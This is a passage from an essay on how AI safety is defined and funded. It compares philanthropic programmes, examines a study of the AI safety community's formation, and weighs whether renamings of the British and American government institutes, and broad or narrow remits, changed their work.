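Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has long been one of the largest private funders. In February 2025 it invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. The topics included ways to control untrustworthy models, tests for dangerous behaviour, and methods for seeing what happens inside a model. The funder mainly wanted to reduce the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI.

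Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) also asks for technical research, but applicants can propose work that matches none of the listed questions if it clearly serves the same scientific objectives.

Ten American foundations, including the MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla foundations, announced Humanity AI in October 2025 and promised $500 million over five years. The money is for projects on democracy, education, culture, work and security. Much of this work would count as AI safety under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, but the foundations presented the initiative as an effort to give people more say over AI's future.

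The largest promise came from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to medical research and "AI resilience", without a fixed timetable. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on these areas, jobs and community programmes. Its resilience work includes children's safety, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models.

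The table applies each programme's stated criteria to five kinds of project. Some answers are judgement calls, and funders do make exceptions.

| Programme | Model evaluations | Alignment research | Election resilience | Environmental reporting | Public participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK systemic grants | If about a sector such as health | Unlikely | Probably | Unlikely | If it makes a system more resilient |
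| UK Alignment Project | If they test alignment or control | Yes | No | No | Unlikely |
| Coefficient Giving's 2025 call | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | Yes | Unlikely | No | Unlikely |
| Humanity AI | If they serve one of the five areas | Unlikely | Yes | Not a named area | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unlikely | Unclear |

Someone who wants to protect elections from AI can find money, though mostly from funders who don't call the work AI safety. If Humanity AI divided its promised money equally between its areas, democracy would get $20 million a year, more than the American centre's whole budget.

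Environmental reporting does not clearly fit any of these programmes, though environmental charities and energy agencies could still pay to measure the data centre's water use. Definitions do not seem to determine funding. Engineers have counted environmental damage as a safety harm for decades, yet none of these funders made it a priority, while democracy, which the engineers' definition leaves out, has a large fund.

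### How a community and its funders grew together

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, *First Monday*, 2024) examines how the modern AI safety community formed. It describes this community as an "epistemic community", a group whose members share moral commitments and ways of deciding what is true. Many members came to AI through effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways to do good, or through longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future should be a major priority.

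The researchers analysed four places where this community produces its ideas and recruits members:

- online forums and career advice
- forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive
- AI safety research
- prize competitions

Forums, career advice, competitions and research groups support one another. For example, a student might read on a forum that AI could cause human extinction, get career advice recommending work on the problem, enter a competition and then join a research group that the same donors support. By then the student has learned a definition of AI safety and met people who will pay for work that fits it. Competitions tie the definition to money especially directly, because somebody has to decide which questions qualify for the prize.

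The study is good evidence that ideas, careers and money reinforced one another, but it can't show which mattered most. Ahmed and colleagues chose four sites within one community and interpreted them closely. They didn't compare it with a similar community that used a different definition, or with one that used the same definition but had no wealthy donors. The study also has little on government institutes, which were only just starting when it came out. A close-knit community with rich supporters can still be right about a danger, so we can't judge whether its beliefs are true from how they spread.

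### Does the word move the money?

*Whose Safety?* argues that the definition of AI safety affects who gets authority and money. Silva and Oduro apply their argument about company frameworks to policy as well. If they are right, changing the official meaning of "safety" should change what researchers do.

The renamings give mixed support.

| Case | Name changed? | Work changed? |
|---|---|---|
| British institute's work on bias | Yes | Yes, ministers ruled it out as a focus |
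| British institute's work on persuasion | Yes | No, it continued |
| American centre's mission statement, 2026 | Yes | No, apart from "SI" in place of "AI" |
| American centre's reports on models, 2026 | Not yet | Yes, it stopped publishing them |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No | Yes, it dropped four subjects |

In these cases the name was a poor guide to the work. Written instructions about scope were a better guide but still left out much of it. The announcement that Britain's institute would focus on security gave no indication that it would have a team studying schools and the labour market.

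Funders may also choose a definition that suits what they already wanted to do. Open Philanthropy is a fairly clear example. In 2016 its head, Holden Karnofsky, justified making "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence" a priority by arguing that the risks could be extremely large, that few other donors were working on them, and that money might help. Open Philanthropy's concern with catastrophe came before its choice of definition, and it could have called the subject something else without changing many of its grants. The same is probably true of Humanity AI, since several of its members had supported work on democracy, education and the arts long before chatbots became popular.

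For the government institutes, politics looks like the more important cause. Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, and the American institute's new remit followed within months. In Britain, Kyle announced the new name three days after an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. Neither Britain nor the United States signed the summit's declaration. The timing doesn't prove that Kyle wanted to please Washington. He also had domestic reasons, and the announcement presented security as a way to build public confidence in AI and so help the economy grow.

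Fearnley and Habli note that political actors sometimes deliberately broaden a harm-related concept to make a social problem seem more serious. Politicians can also narrow a concept to make a problem seem like someone else's responsibility.

Once a programme exists, its definition still has some influence of its own over who gets money. An ecologist with an excellent plan for measuring the data centre's effect on the wetland can't get money from the Alignment Project, because the plan has nothing to do with alignment. The ecologist may read the criteria and not apply. But the people who created the programme chose both its subject and its size, so the definition doesn't explain why there is £27 million for alignment and no similar fund for wetlands.

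A funder could test the effect of the label "AI safety". It could invite proposals from 2,000 researchers, describing the programme as "AI safety" to a randomly chosen half and as "preventing harm from AI" to the rest, with the same budget, eligible topics and reviewers. If many more political scientists and ecologists applied under the second description, the label alone would be keeping people out. The test wouldn't show why the funder wanted to prevent those harms, but it would be much better evidence of the label's effect than a handful of renamings.

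### Whether a broad remit protects neglected harms

Supporters of a broad remit can point out that an institute with expert staff and early access to new models can study things that outsiders can't. If nobody in the institute is responsible for discrimination, its testers may never look for it, even when they have the model and could test for it cheaply. A department that runs a small separate scheme on fairness won't necessarily get the same access. Britain's original plan dealt with this reasonably well by making societal impacts one of the institute's four areas and requiring it to build on other organisations' work.

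But a small institution can easily take on too much. If the American centre split $10 million a year between biological weapons, elections and rivers, it would not protect many elections or rivers. A broad remit can also bring in subjects on which political parties disagree, which worried Albergotti. An official who has to decide whether a chatbot is biased against conservatives will anger people either way, and some of them may later control the budget.

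The American case partly supports that worry, since complaints about censorship accompanied the first renaming. But the narrower remit did not keep politics out. The centre was concentrating on cyberattacks and weapons when it lost two directors in a few months, stopped publishing its reports and came under closer White House control. Decisions about powerful models affect rich companies and relations with China, so they would be political even if nobody mentioned diversity or the climate. An institute's independence may depend more on a basis in law, a secure budget and the right to publish results that ministers dislike than on how many harms it studies.

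The British institute suggests a compromise of keeping the study of wider harms but describing it as resilience. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan strongly supported this approach in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay that calls societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They want institutions to adapt whether or not AI leads to superintelligence.

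Resilience has a political advantage because many of its measures help everyone. Paper ballots, for example, protect an election from a cyberattack whichever party is ahead, and officials can pay for them without ruling on which political claims are false. Resilience works less well for harms that fall on some people while the system keeps running. In Deepak P's example, an AI turned down the woman's job application, but the employer could still fill the job. She needs somebody to test the software for discrimination, which is no longer a priority for either institute.
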